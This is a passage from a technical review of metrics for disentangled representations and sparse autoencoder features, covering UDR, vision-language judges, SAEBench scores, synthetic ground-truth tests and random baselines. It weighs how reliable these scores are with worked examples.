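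The first premise depends on the factors being independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. The second is true by definition. A label-free score therefore needs an assumption about which factors are likely to be real, such as that real factors tend to change one at a time or that they affect the image by different amounts. The score can work well on data where its assumption holds, but the images alone are not enough to confirm that it does.

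### Scores taken from training

Training already produces several numbers without using labels. Locatello and colleagues tested four: the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the variational bound (the training objective that combines these two) and the total correlation, which measures how far the units of the sampled vector are from being independent.

Locatello and colleagues compared how these numbers and the supervised scores ranked the trained models. Some of the rank correlations were clearly different from zero, but they followed no consistent pattern across scores and data sets, so the team concluded that choosing models by these numbers was unlikely to succeed. The numbers were also of little use for judging how well simple predictors could recover the factors from a code, with rank correlations from mildly negative to mildly positive.

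A decoder can rebuild an image equally well from a code and from a rotated version of it, so reconstruction error may not distinguish the two. Total correlation may not either, because it is zero before and after the rotation when the units are independent and normal with equal variance.

### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Duan and colleagues propose Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a score that compares models with one another instead of with labels. It assumes that disentangled models of the same data resemble each other, while entangled models differ. Researchers also compare sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds to check their features.

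1. Train several models with each setting, differing only in their random seed.
2. Pair each model with P others that have the same settings.
3. For each pair, encode the same images with both models, and record in a table R how strongly each unit a of the first model is related to each unit b of the second, ignoring signs.
4. Reduce the table to a number that is high if every active unit has exactly one counterpart in the other model.
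5. Report the median of these numbers over the P comparisons.

The entries of R are either rank correlations or the weights of a lasso that predicts one model's units from the other's. Duan and colleagues mostly use the lasso, which worked slightly better. A unit is active if its average KL penalty exceeds 0.01. If the two models have d₁ and d₂ active units, the number in step 4 is

[Σ_b r_b² / Σₐ R(a, b) + Σₐ rₐ² / Σ_b R(a, b)] / (d₁ + d₂),

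where r_b is the largest entry for unit b, rₐ is the largest entry for unit a, and the outer sums include only active units. Each term is the strength of a unit's best match multiplied by that match's share of all the unit's matches. Reordering the units or flipping their signs makes no difference.

The next table applies the formula to pairs of small codes with two independent four-valued factors, using ordinary correlations as the entries of R.

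| First model | Second model | UDR |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One-to-one, reordered | 1 |
| One-to-one | Rotated by 22.5° | 0.65 |
| One-to-one | Rotated by 45° | 0.35 |
| Rotated by 45° | Rotated by 45° | 1 |
| Merged, 4·f1 + f2 | Merged, 4·f1 + f2 | 1 |
| Merged, 4·f1 + f2 | Merged, f1 + 4·f2 | 0.47 |
| Duplicated | Duplicated | 0.5 |
| Dropped, f1 only | Dropped, f1 only | 1 |
| One-to-one | Dropped, f1 only | 0.67 |

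Two models with the same code get a UDR of 1 if no unit is duplicated, even if both merge the factors or drop one of them. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that UDR doesn't penalise missing factors. Models that learn only some of the factors often score higher, because current methods tend to separate factors more cleanly when they encode fewer of them. Duan and colleagues suggest choosing the best model for each number of active units.

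The last row also differs from what they intended. They divide by the number of active units so that a pair will count as highly similar when one model has learned a subset of the other's factors. But the extra unit has no counterpart and contributes zero, so the pair gets only two thirds of the maximum.

The score also depends on the number of active units, which is another reason to compare only models with the same number. Suppose every seed rotates the factors by a random angle. With two active units, half of the pairs of models differ by less than 22.5 degrees, allowing for reordered units and flipped signs, so the median score is still 0.65. With ten units, it would be only about 0.15. Duan and colleagues counted anything above 0.4 as high when they sorted trained models into bands for inspection, so the two-unit median would count as high despite the random rotations.

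### How well UDR predicts the supervised scores

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on the dSprites and Shapes3D models from the 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues. They compared it with four supervised scores: the beta-VAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and DCI disentanglement.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| UDR within settings, with the supervised scores | 0.54 |
| UDR across all settings, with the supervised scores | 0.60 |
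| Supervised scores with one another | 0.67 |

By this measure, UDR can replace a supervised score almost as well as another supervised score can. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, UDR and a supervised score would order about 29% of model pairs differently (at their average correlation of 0.60), compared with 26% for two supervised scores (at an average of 0.67). But the correlation between UDR and MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the training method, the data set and the version of UDR.

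Part of the agreement probably comes from settings rather than individual models. Within one setting, a good model paired mostly with bad ones gets a low UDR, so the group's scores move towards their average. Duan and colleagues call this the herd effect, and it also prevents UDR from finding a single disentangled model among many entangled ones. They therefore recommend comparing models within a setting to choose settings, and across all settings to choose individual models.

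UDR can work with few comparisons per model. For beta-VAEs on dSprites, its rank correlation with the beta-VAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45. Most of the computation goes into training models with several seeds, which someone who needs only one model might not otherwise do.

UDR also correlated with two measures other than the usual disentanglement scores. Its average rank correlation with a measure of fairness in classification was 0.8, compared with 0.72 for the supervised scores in an earlier study. Its rank correlation with how quickly a simulated agent learned to sort coloured shapes into groups was 0.56. That test used 30 pretrained models with three values of β, so some of the correlation may be due to β itself.

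Duan and colleagues argue that UDR is often right when it disagrees with a supervised score. Two dSprites models mentioned earlier had traversals that contradicted their FactorVAE scores. The visibly better one had a UDR of 0.607 and the other 0.444. UDR disagreed most with DCI disentanglement for beta-VAEs on dSprites, and the traversals again matched UDR better. These are selected examples judged by eye, so they show that supervised scores can fail but not how often UDR does better.

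### Why the models might agree

If a model only had to fit the images, different seeds could rotate the factors differently. Duan and colleagues rely on a 2019 analysis by Rolinek and colleagues, who found that variational autoencoders favour particular axes because of how researchers usually build them.

The encoder adds independent noise to each unit, and training with this noise pushes the decoder towards a local form of principal component analysis. Around any given image, small changes in different units then change the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. Factors that change the image by different amounts tend to end up in different units. For example, moving a shape usually affects more pixels than resizing it, so position and size separate.

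This provides the extra assumption that a label-free score needs, which is that the real factors coincide with these principal directions. The argument is weaker for factors with equal effects. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites change the image by similar amounts, and if the amounts were exactly equal, every rotation of the two would satisfy the condition equally well.

Rolinek and colleagues tested their analysis only on the beta-VAE. The analysis applies when training switches off some units, which Duan and colleagues found happened with every method they studied except DIP-VAE-I. On average, about three of the ten units were idle. UDR may not suit other kinds of model, and Duan and colleagues advise checking it on labelled data sets first.

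### Agreement on a wrong code

The most serious objection to UDR is that models can agree because they share a bias. If the principal directions of the data don't match the factors someone cares about, every seed may learn the same mixture of factors, and UDR will score it highly. The Shapes3D models of Träuble and colleagues are a likely case, since two units typically each mixed the correlated size and angle, though UDR would reach a high score only if different seeds learned this same mixture.

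Duan and colleagues would partly accept this result, because they regard any description that suits the data and the model as legitimate. That view is sensible for colour, which can be described equally well in several ways, but less convincing for size and angle if a user wants to change one without the other.

Models can also learn good codes that don't match each other. UDR assumes that each factor is a single number and that units rise or fall steadily with it. Suppose two models encode an angle by its sine and cosine but measure it from reference lines 45 degrees apart. Each unit of one model is then an even mixture of both units of the other, and the pair scores 0.35, like the rotated code in the table.

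### ModelCentrality and the shape of image sets

ModelCentrality, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2020, also relies on agreement between models. It treats the units of one generative model as if they were the recorded factors. The first model generates images with one of its units held fixed, and the second model gets a FactorVAE score on those images. The two models then swap roles, and the average of the two scores is their similarity. The method selects the model with the highest average similarity to the others. Using generated images solves the problem of holding a factor fixed, because a generative model can fix its own units. But if most of the models mixed the factors in the same way, the method would still select one of them.

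Zhou and colleagues (2021) score a single generative model without comparing it with others. They fix one unit at several values in turn, generate a set of images for each value, and compare the shapes of these sets. They make the comparison with persistent homology, which links points over growing distances and records the pieces and holes that appear. If the unit controls a single factor, the sets should have similar shapes.

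Counting pieces and holes cannot always reveal a rotation. If two factors each vary along a line, the images generated with one unit fixed form a line, whether that unit encodes one factor or the sum of both. The score can then distinguish the two codes only by the distances at which the points link up.

### Vision-language models as judges

A machine can also supply the labels. Barami and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. It describes the differences between pairs of samples, and a language model groups these descriptions into factors, such as hair colour or lighting. After rare factors are removed, the vision-language model labels every sample with a value for each remaining factor. It can also evaluate the decoder's output, for example by checking whether swapping units changed only the hair colour.

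They compared these labels with human annotations for 100 samples from a collection of videos of people talking.

| Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 100% |
| Background | 92% |
| Hair colour | 84% |
| Hair style | 81% |
| Lighting | 72% |
| Shirt colour | 63% |

Errors of this size lower the scores of even a perfect code. If a factor has two equally common values and 15% of the labels are wrong at random, a unit that encodes the factor perfectly has 0.39 bits of information about the labels instead of 1 bit. Random errors affect all models and may leave their ranking unchanged. Systematic errors are worse. If the judge misreads hair colour in dim light, the labels for hair colour will depend partly on lighting, and a unit that encodes only lighting will appear to encode both.

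Barami and colleagues compared how methods ranked under a fully automatic evaluation and under one based on true labels. They used two computer-drawn data sets, one of animated characters and one based on Shapes3D, and averaged four scores for each method. They report almost perfect agreement between the two rankings. This is encouraging, but the benchmark has only six methods, and such images are much easier to label than real videos. They could not run a useful version of this test on the talking faces, because current methods fail to disentangle them. Even their best model blurred the faces and mixed the background with other factors.

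Scoring with a judge still depends on a choice of factors, but that choice comes from a vision-language model and its prompts rather than from the makers of the data set. Users can add factors that the model missed.

### What "label-free" can mean

Some papers describe a score as label-free even though computing it uses recorded factors. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on videos of robots and people without action labels. The model infers a code for what changed between two frames and uses it to predict the second frame from the first. The code has four groups of units, which training pushes apart.

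| Score | GDLAM | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| MIG | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| DCI | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Yang and colleagues call these scores label-free because the model was trained without factor labels, but they computed the scores by comparing the codes with seven recorded quantities in 5,000 robot movements. Six of the quantities describe the motion of the robot's hand and one describes its gripper. These are therefore ordinary supervised scores of an unsupervised model, like most of those in the study by Locatello and colleagues. The choice of factors matters here too, because Yang and colleagues want to separate camera motion, moving objects and contact between objects, and none of these is among the seven quantities.

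The Modularity scores are also hard to compare, because Yang and colleagues pool the information within each group before applying the formula, and they treat each rival method's whole code as a single group. A code with equal information about all seven quantities scores 0 as one group. If the same code is divided into four groups, three with information about two quantities each and the fourth about one, it scores (3 × 0.83 + 1)/4, or about 0.88. A rival method could have perfectly modular units and still score 0 because its code wasn't divided into groups.

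Another of their tests needs no recorded factors. They changed one group at a time and measured how strongly each group responded, and they also tried to predict each group from the others. The changed group's response averaged 0.91, and the response in other groups averaged 0.05. The other groups explained 14% of a group's variance. This is good evidence that the groups are separate, but it doesn't show that they correspond to separate causes in the video. A rotated code of two independent, normally distributed factors would pass the same test, because either unit can change without the other and neither helps predict the other.

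## Scoring the features of sparse autoencoders

The internal states of a language model have no recorded factors, and researchers have not agreed on what the factors would be. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for splitting these states into separate parts, and they have their own set of scores.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 numbers, and a single number usually helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation x as a much longer code h with few non-zero entries, then rebuilds the activation from it:

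h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the basic version, training chooses the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes the entries of h towards zero. Researchers call each entry of h a feature. An active feature adds its column of W_D to the reconstruction, so every activation becomes a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as "this text is in French".

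dSprites has a list of factors because someone wrote the program that drew the images. Nobody wrote down which concepts a language model should use, how many there are, or whether each one has a single direction. People can label text for a few concepts, such as its language or sentiment, but these cover only a small part of a dictionary with 65,000 features.

### The scores in use

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight scores that have become the standard set. The oldest two are sparsity and reconstruction. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of active features per token. One can measure reconstruction by replacing the activation with its rebuilt version and checking how well the model still predicts the next token. If the model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when zeros replace the activation, and is 2.4 with the rebuilt activation, the *loss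 recovered* is (2.4 − 10)/(2 − 10) = 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time and still explain nothing.

An automated explanation score uses a second language model, which reads examples that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. A judge then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

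Sparse probing uses examples labelled for a concept, such as positive sentiment. It selects the k features whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on those features alone. With k = 1, this is close to a test of compactness. Like MIG, sparse probing does not penalise merging, because a feature that fires for two concepts can help predict both.

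The sparsity penalty encourages a fault called *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so separate "pig" and "mammal" features would both be active in a text about pigs. The autoencoder can use one fewer active feature if the "pig" feature adds both directions and the "mammal" feature is active only for other mammals. Reconstruction is just as good, but the "mammal" feature now has an arbitrary gap. The absorption score measures such gaps in features for a word's first letter.

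RAVEL, a test by Huang and colleagues, changes one attribute and checks whether others stay the same. To change the country a model associates with Paris, for example, the test trains a mask that selects which feature values to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", then decodes the result and puts it back into the model. Ideally, the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success of the intended change (*cause*) and the absence of side effects (*isolation*). An intervention that did nothing would therefore score 0.5, as long as the reconstruction preserved the model's answers.

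Two further tests measure how switching off features affects probes. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a probe has learned to predict profession partly from gender, and removing the gender features should correct this. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removing the features for one profession should harm only the probe for that profession. The eighth score tests whether suppressing features removes a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while preserving its other knowledge.

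### Whether the scores rank autoencoders alike

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The autoencoders' rankings differed considerably from score to score.

The Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones also have to reconstruct the activation, did best on five of the eight scores at common levels of sparsity, but it did worse than two simpler types on reconstruction. The original ReLU type had the worst reconstruction, but its less sparse versions did best on sparse probing with a single feature. Two other types ranked in opposite orders on absorption and loss recovered.

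Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and explanation scores. For most types of autoencoder, they worsened absorption and SCR, probably because a larger dictionary splits one concept across several narrower features. The best L0 also depended on which score was used. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka autoencoders lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the scores into one number, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

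Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how well the scores agree. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 across four deliberately different autoencoders and 0.08 across four similar ones that differed in a single training setting. At these averages, two scores would order roughly a third of the pairs of autoencoders differently in the first group and nearly half in the second, which is about what chance would produce. Individual correlations mean little, though, because each compares rankings of only four items. Chanin calls the correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing with one feature and with ten features a stark disagreement, but two unrelated rankings of four items have a correlation that low or lower 37.5% of the time.

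Some of this disagreement is noise. Chanin computed each score five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, and calculated the minimum difference between two single results that would be reliable. This minimum is only 0.008 for a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five. For TPP with ten features removed, it is about 0.04, more than the autoencoder's score of 0.025.

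The training seed also affects which autoencoder ranks first. Chanin trained each of the four similar autoencoders from three seeds. On several scores, including SCR at its usual setting, a different type scored best with each seed. Only seven of 34 scores separated the four types more clearly than chance would, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

A more basic problem with SCR and TPP is that, with 500 features removed, both scores fell as training continued, which would suggest that training makes an autoencoder worse. Chanin advises against using either metric.

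### Restoring the true features

If we knew the true features, we could check which scores to trust. Researchers have tried to arrange this in two ways. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used language models trained on the moves of chess and Othello games. The moves determine the position of every piece, so the positions serve as known factors, much like those of dSprites. Makelov and colleagues used a task in which a model completes a sentence about two people with the right name. Earlier work had traced how a model does this, so they could build a labeled dictionary and compare a sparse autoencoder with it. Both methods work only for a narrow skill, and the model need not represent the board positions that we compute.

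The third way is to generate synthetic activations, so that the true directions are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. The paper measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest learned one. A set of 3,200 random directions would average about 0.35 on this measure, so the scores need a random baseline for comparison.

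Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic set in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 true features, some much more common than others, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is. They again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. One type of autoencoder reconstructed better by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

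Chanin then used these data to test the scores. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 features each and measured their quality in two ways. GT-MCC matches learned directions to true ones and averages their cosine similarity. GT-F1 measures whether each learned feature is active at the same times as its true counterpart. The table gives the rank correlation of three scores with both measures, using only tasks about features common enough for the autoencoders to learn.

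| Score | Features used or removed | With GT-MCC | With GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best, although with 16 features nearly every autoencoder reaches 99% accuracy on single features while GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR goes from fairly good to misleading as more features are removed. Even with the usual ten removed, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

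Chanin counts a score as valid if it follows either measure of quality. This standard is lenient, since TPP with 500 features removed correlates at 0.60 with one measure and −0.49 with the other. Knowing all the true features therefore does not settle the disagreement, because researchers must still decide whether finding the right directions matters more than activating at the right times. The test also assumes that real activations, like the synthetic ones, are sparse sums of fixed directions.

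### Random baselines

A useful score should be clearly lower for an autoencoder that has learned nothing. Chanin compared a standard autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with two damaged versions. One keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder, so every feature adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other has random weights, with a threshold that keeps the usual number of features active.

| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
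|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated explanation don't use the decoder, so useless reconstructions don't lower an autoencoder's score. The random version also scores surprisingly well on both. If guessing scores 0.5 in sparse probing, the random version's lead over guessing is about two thirds of the trained autoencoder's. As with the large untrained network on dSprites, a few of the many random features will happen to follow any given concept.

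According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a stronger result, that random features match trained ones on explanation, sparse probing and editing the model's behaviour. In Chanin's table, the random version is clearly worse on all three. The results may differ because different parts were random in each study. Chanin's random version had no training apart from the choice of threshold.

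One can also randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can interpret even randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind language models. If so, a good explanation score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, because some features may follow patterns in the text.

### Features that recur across seeds

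Paulo and Belrose trained the same autoencoder on the same data with different random seeds and found that the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Song and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and propose measuring it with a version of MCC that compares two trained autoencoders. This is close to Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking and has the same weakness. If the sparsity penalty makes every run absorb "mammal" into "pig", the metric will count the faulty feature as consistent.

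Low consistency is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model has 16,384 equally useful features and each autoencoder has room for 4,096. If every run learns a random quarter of them perfectly, two runs will share about 25% of their features, even though none of the features is wrong. An overlap of 30% is therefore a serious problem if a dictionary is meant to be the definitive list of the model's concepts, but it matters less if the goal is a sample of real ones.

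### Four labelled concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied the older metrics directly to language models. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and compared them with linear probes trained on the labels.

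The probes had clearly higher MCC than the autoencoders, except when two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows which concepts to look for should use a supervised method. Autoencoders trained on a large collection of ordinary text did about as well as the best of those trained on the special sentences.

Mueller and colleagues used the extended DCI scores to find out why the autoencoders' MCC was low. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for all types of autoencoder, but completeness was low. Most features followed one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy. The duplicated code has the same pattern, so MIG would again be low and DCI disentanglement high.

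High disentanglement suggests that raising one feature should change only one concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by *steering*, which means raising the feature most closely related to a concept and measuring the effect on the model. Steering one feature often affected several concepts, though its effect hardly depended on whether another feature was also raised. A feature can therefore score well on measures of dependence and still have side effects when steered.

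### More units than factors

The high disentanglement scores may partly reflect the size of the dictionaries. Joshi and colleagues constructed codes in which every unit was a different weighted sum of five independent factors. When they increased the number of units per factor from 1.5 to ten, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80. They call this rise a false positive because the factors were as mixed as before.

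The 22.5-degree code from the section on rotation shows how this can happen. Its two units are

u1 = 0.92·f1 + 0.38·f2 and u2 = −0.38·f1 + 0.92·f2,

and its DCI disentanglement is 0.13 if importance is the absolute weight of a linear probe. Now add two mirror-image units,

u3 = 0.92·f1 − 0.38·f2 and u4 = 0.38·f1 + 0.92·f2.

Adding u1 and u3 cancels f2, so a probe can recover f1 from these two units alone. A lasso selects this solution because its absolute weights sum to 1.08, compared with 1.31 for the solution with u1 and u2. It recovers f2 from u2 and u4 in the same way. Completeness is only 0.5, but disentanglement is 1 because each unit now matters for only one factor, even though all four units still mix f1 and f2.

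Mueller and colleagues also found high disentanglement with low completeness, and raising a mixed feature would cause the kind of side effects they saw. But the example can't fully explain their results. Their importances came from a measure designed for decision trees, and trees can't cancel units against each other so easily. Also, the models' original activations did not get high disentanglement scores, even though they had far more units than there were concepts.

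Joshi and colleagues found no metric that stayed constant for every kind of code as units were added. They recommend using several metrics and comparing the code with a control that has as many units as factors.

### The floor for pure noise

Their other warning concerns small samples. Suppose a code consists of random numbers unrelated to the factors. The true correlations are all zero, but in a sample of n examples they vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC then searches m units for the best match to each factor. The chance that a normally distributed value exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so the largest of m values lies near the t for which m·e^(−t²/2) = 1, which is t = √(2 log m). The expected MCC of pure noise is therefore about

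√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. Joshi and colleagues compare this floor with the values they observed for codes with as many units as factors.

| Units per example, m/n | Formula | Observed MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

An MCC of 0.83 would normally look like a success, but here it comes from noise. The gap between the two columns probably arises because the observed values come from a different setting or calculation than the formula's. The formula's values correspond to ten units, since √(2 log 10 / 20) = 0.48. With ten units and 20 examples, the best correlation for each factor averages only about 0.43, and matching each factor to a different unit can only lower the result. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to a loose approximation for small m and to heavy tails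 in small samples, but the approximation is too high for ten units, and sample correlations have lighter tails than a normal distribution because they cannot exceed 1.

Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n, the number of features per example, is above 0.1. Almost any test of a large dictionary exceeds that limit. But by their own formula, the number of examples matters much more than the ratio. For 16,384 features, the floor is 0.44 with 100 examples, 0.14 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 10,000. Even with 10,000 examples, m/n is 1.6, so the test would fail the rule despite its low floor.

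Sparse features can correlate with rare concepts by chance more strongly than the formula suggests. Suppose a concept occurs in three of 1,000 sentences, and each of 16,384 unrelated features is active in three sentences chosen at random. Around 150 of the features will be active in one of the concept's three sentences, which is enough to give each a correlation of 0.33 with the concept.

Their most useful advice is to compute every metric on a random code with the same number of units, factors and examples, and to report the result as a baseline. For sparse autoencoders, shuffling the real codes among the sentences would be better than using uniform noise, because it keeps each feature as rare as it was and removes only its connection with the concepts.

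### Whether the lesson carries over

One could argue from the older metrics that a higher feature score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found better features. The argument is that feature scores measure different properties, so the ranking of autoencoders depends on which score a researcher chooses, and nobody can tell which ranking is right without labels for the true features.

Shuffling the decoder leaves the sparse probing score unchanged but more than halves the RAVEL score, so the two must measure different properties. Reconstruction quality distinguishes similar autoencoders more reliably than any other score, but on synthetic data an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when its features are wrong.

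Rankings of sparse autoencoders also depend on the score used, partly because of measurement error. In Chanin's comparison of similar autoencoders, much of the variation came from training seeds and from changes between checkpoints, whereas measurement error probably explained little of the disagreement among the older scores. More data sets and more seeds would reduce this variation, but they would not make a test of compactness agree with a test of modularity.

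Labels alone would not settle which score to use. The older scores disagreed even though every factor had a label, and the two measures of quality on synthetic data disagree even though every true feature is known. Missing labels add another difficulty, because the concepts that people can label may not be typical of the rest of the dictionary.

One reply to the pessimistic argument is that causal tests don't need a full list of factors. A test of whether one can change the country of Paris without changing its language needs labels for only those two attributes. RAVEL also passed both of Chanin's controls, and its overall score was among the few that could separate similar autoencoders. This is a good reason to prefer such tests, but they detect side effects only on attributes that someone checks. In the steering results of Mueller and colleagues, for example, a test of a single concept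 would have missed the effects on the others. Being causal is also not enough to make a test reliable, because SCR and TPP intervene on features too and did badly in the audit.

Another reply is to measure whether a dictionary is useful for a task, rather than whether its features are the true ones. Chanin cites several such comparisons, and sparse autoencoders did poorly in most of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues found that steering with features was less effective than prompting the model. A team at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results in 2025.

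These results are easier to interpret than a disentanglement score, because the user knows what success means. However, they all involve concepts that someone chose in advance, which gives supervised methods an advantage. A main reason to train a sparse autoencoder is to find concepts that nobody thought to label, and a comparison on labelled concepts can't measure how well the autoencoder does that.
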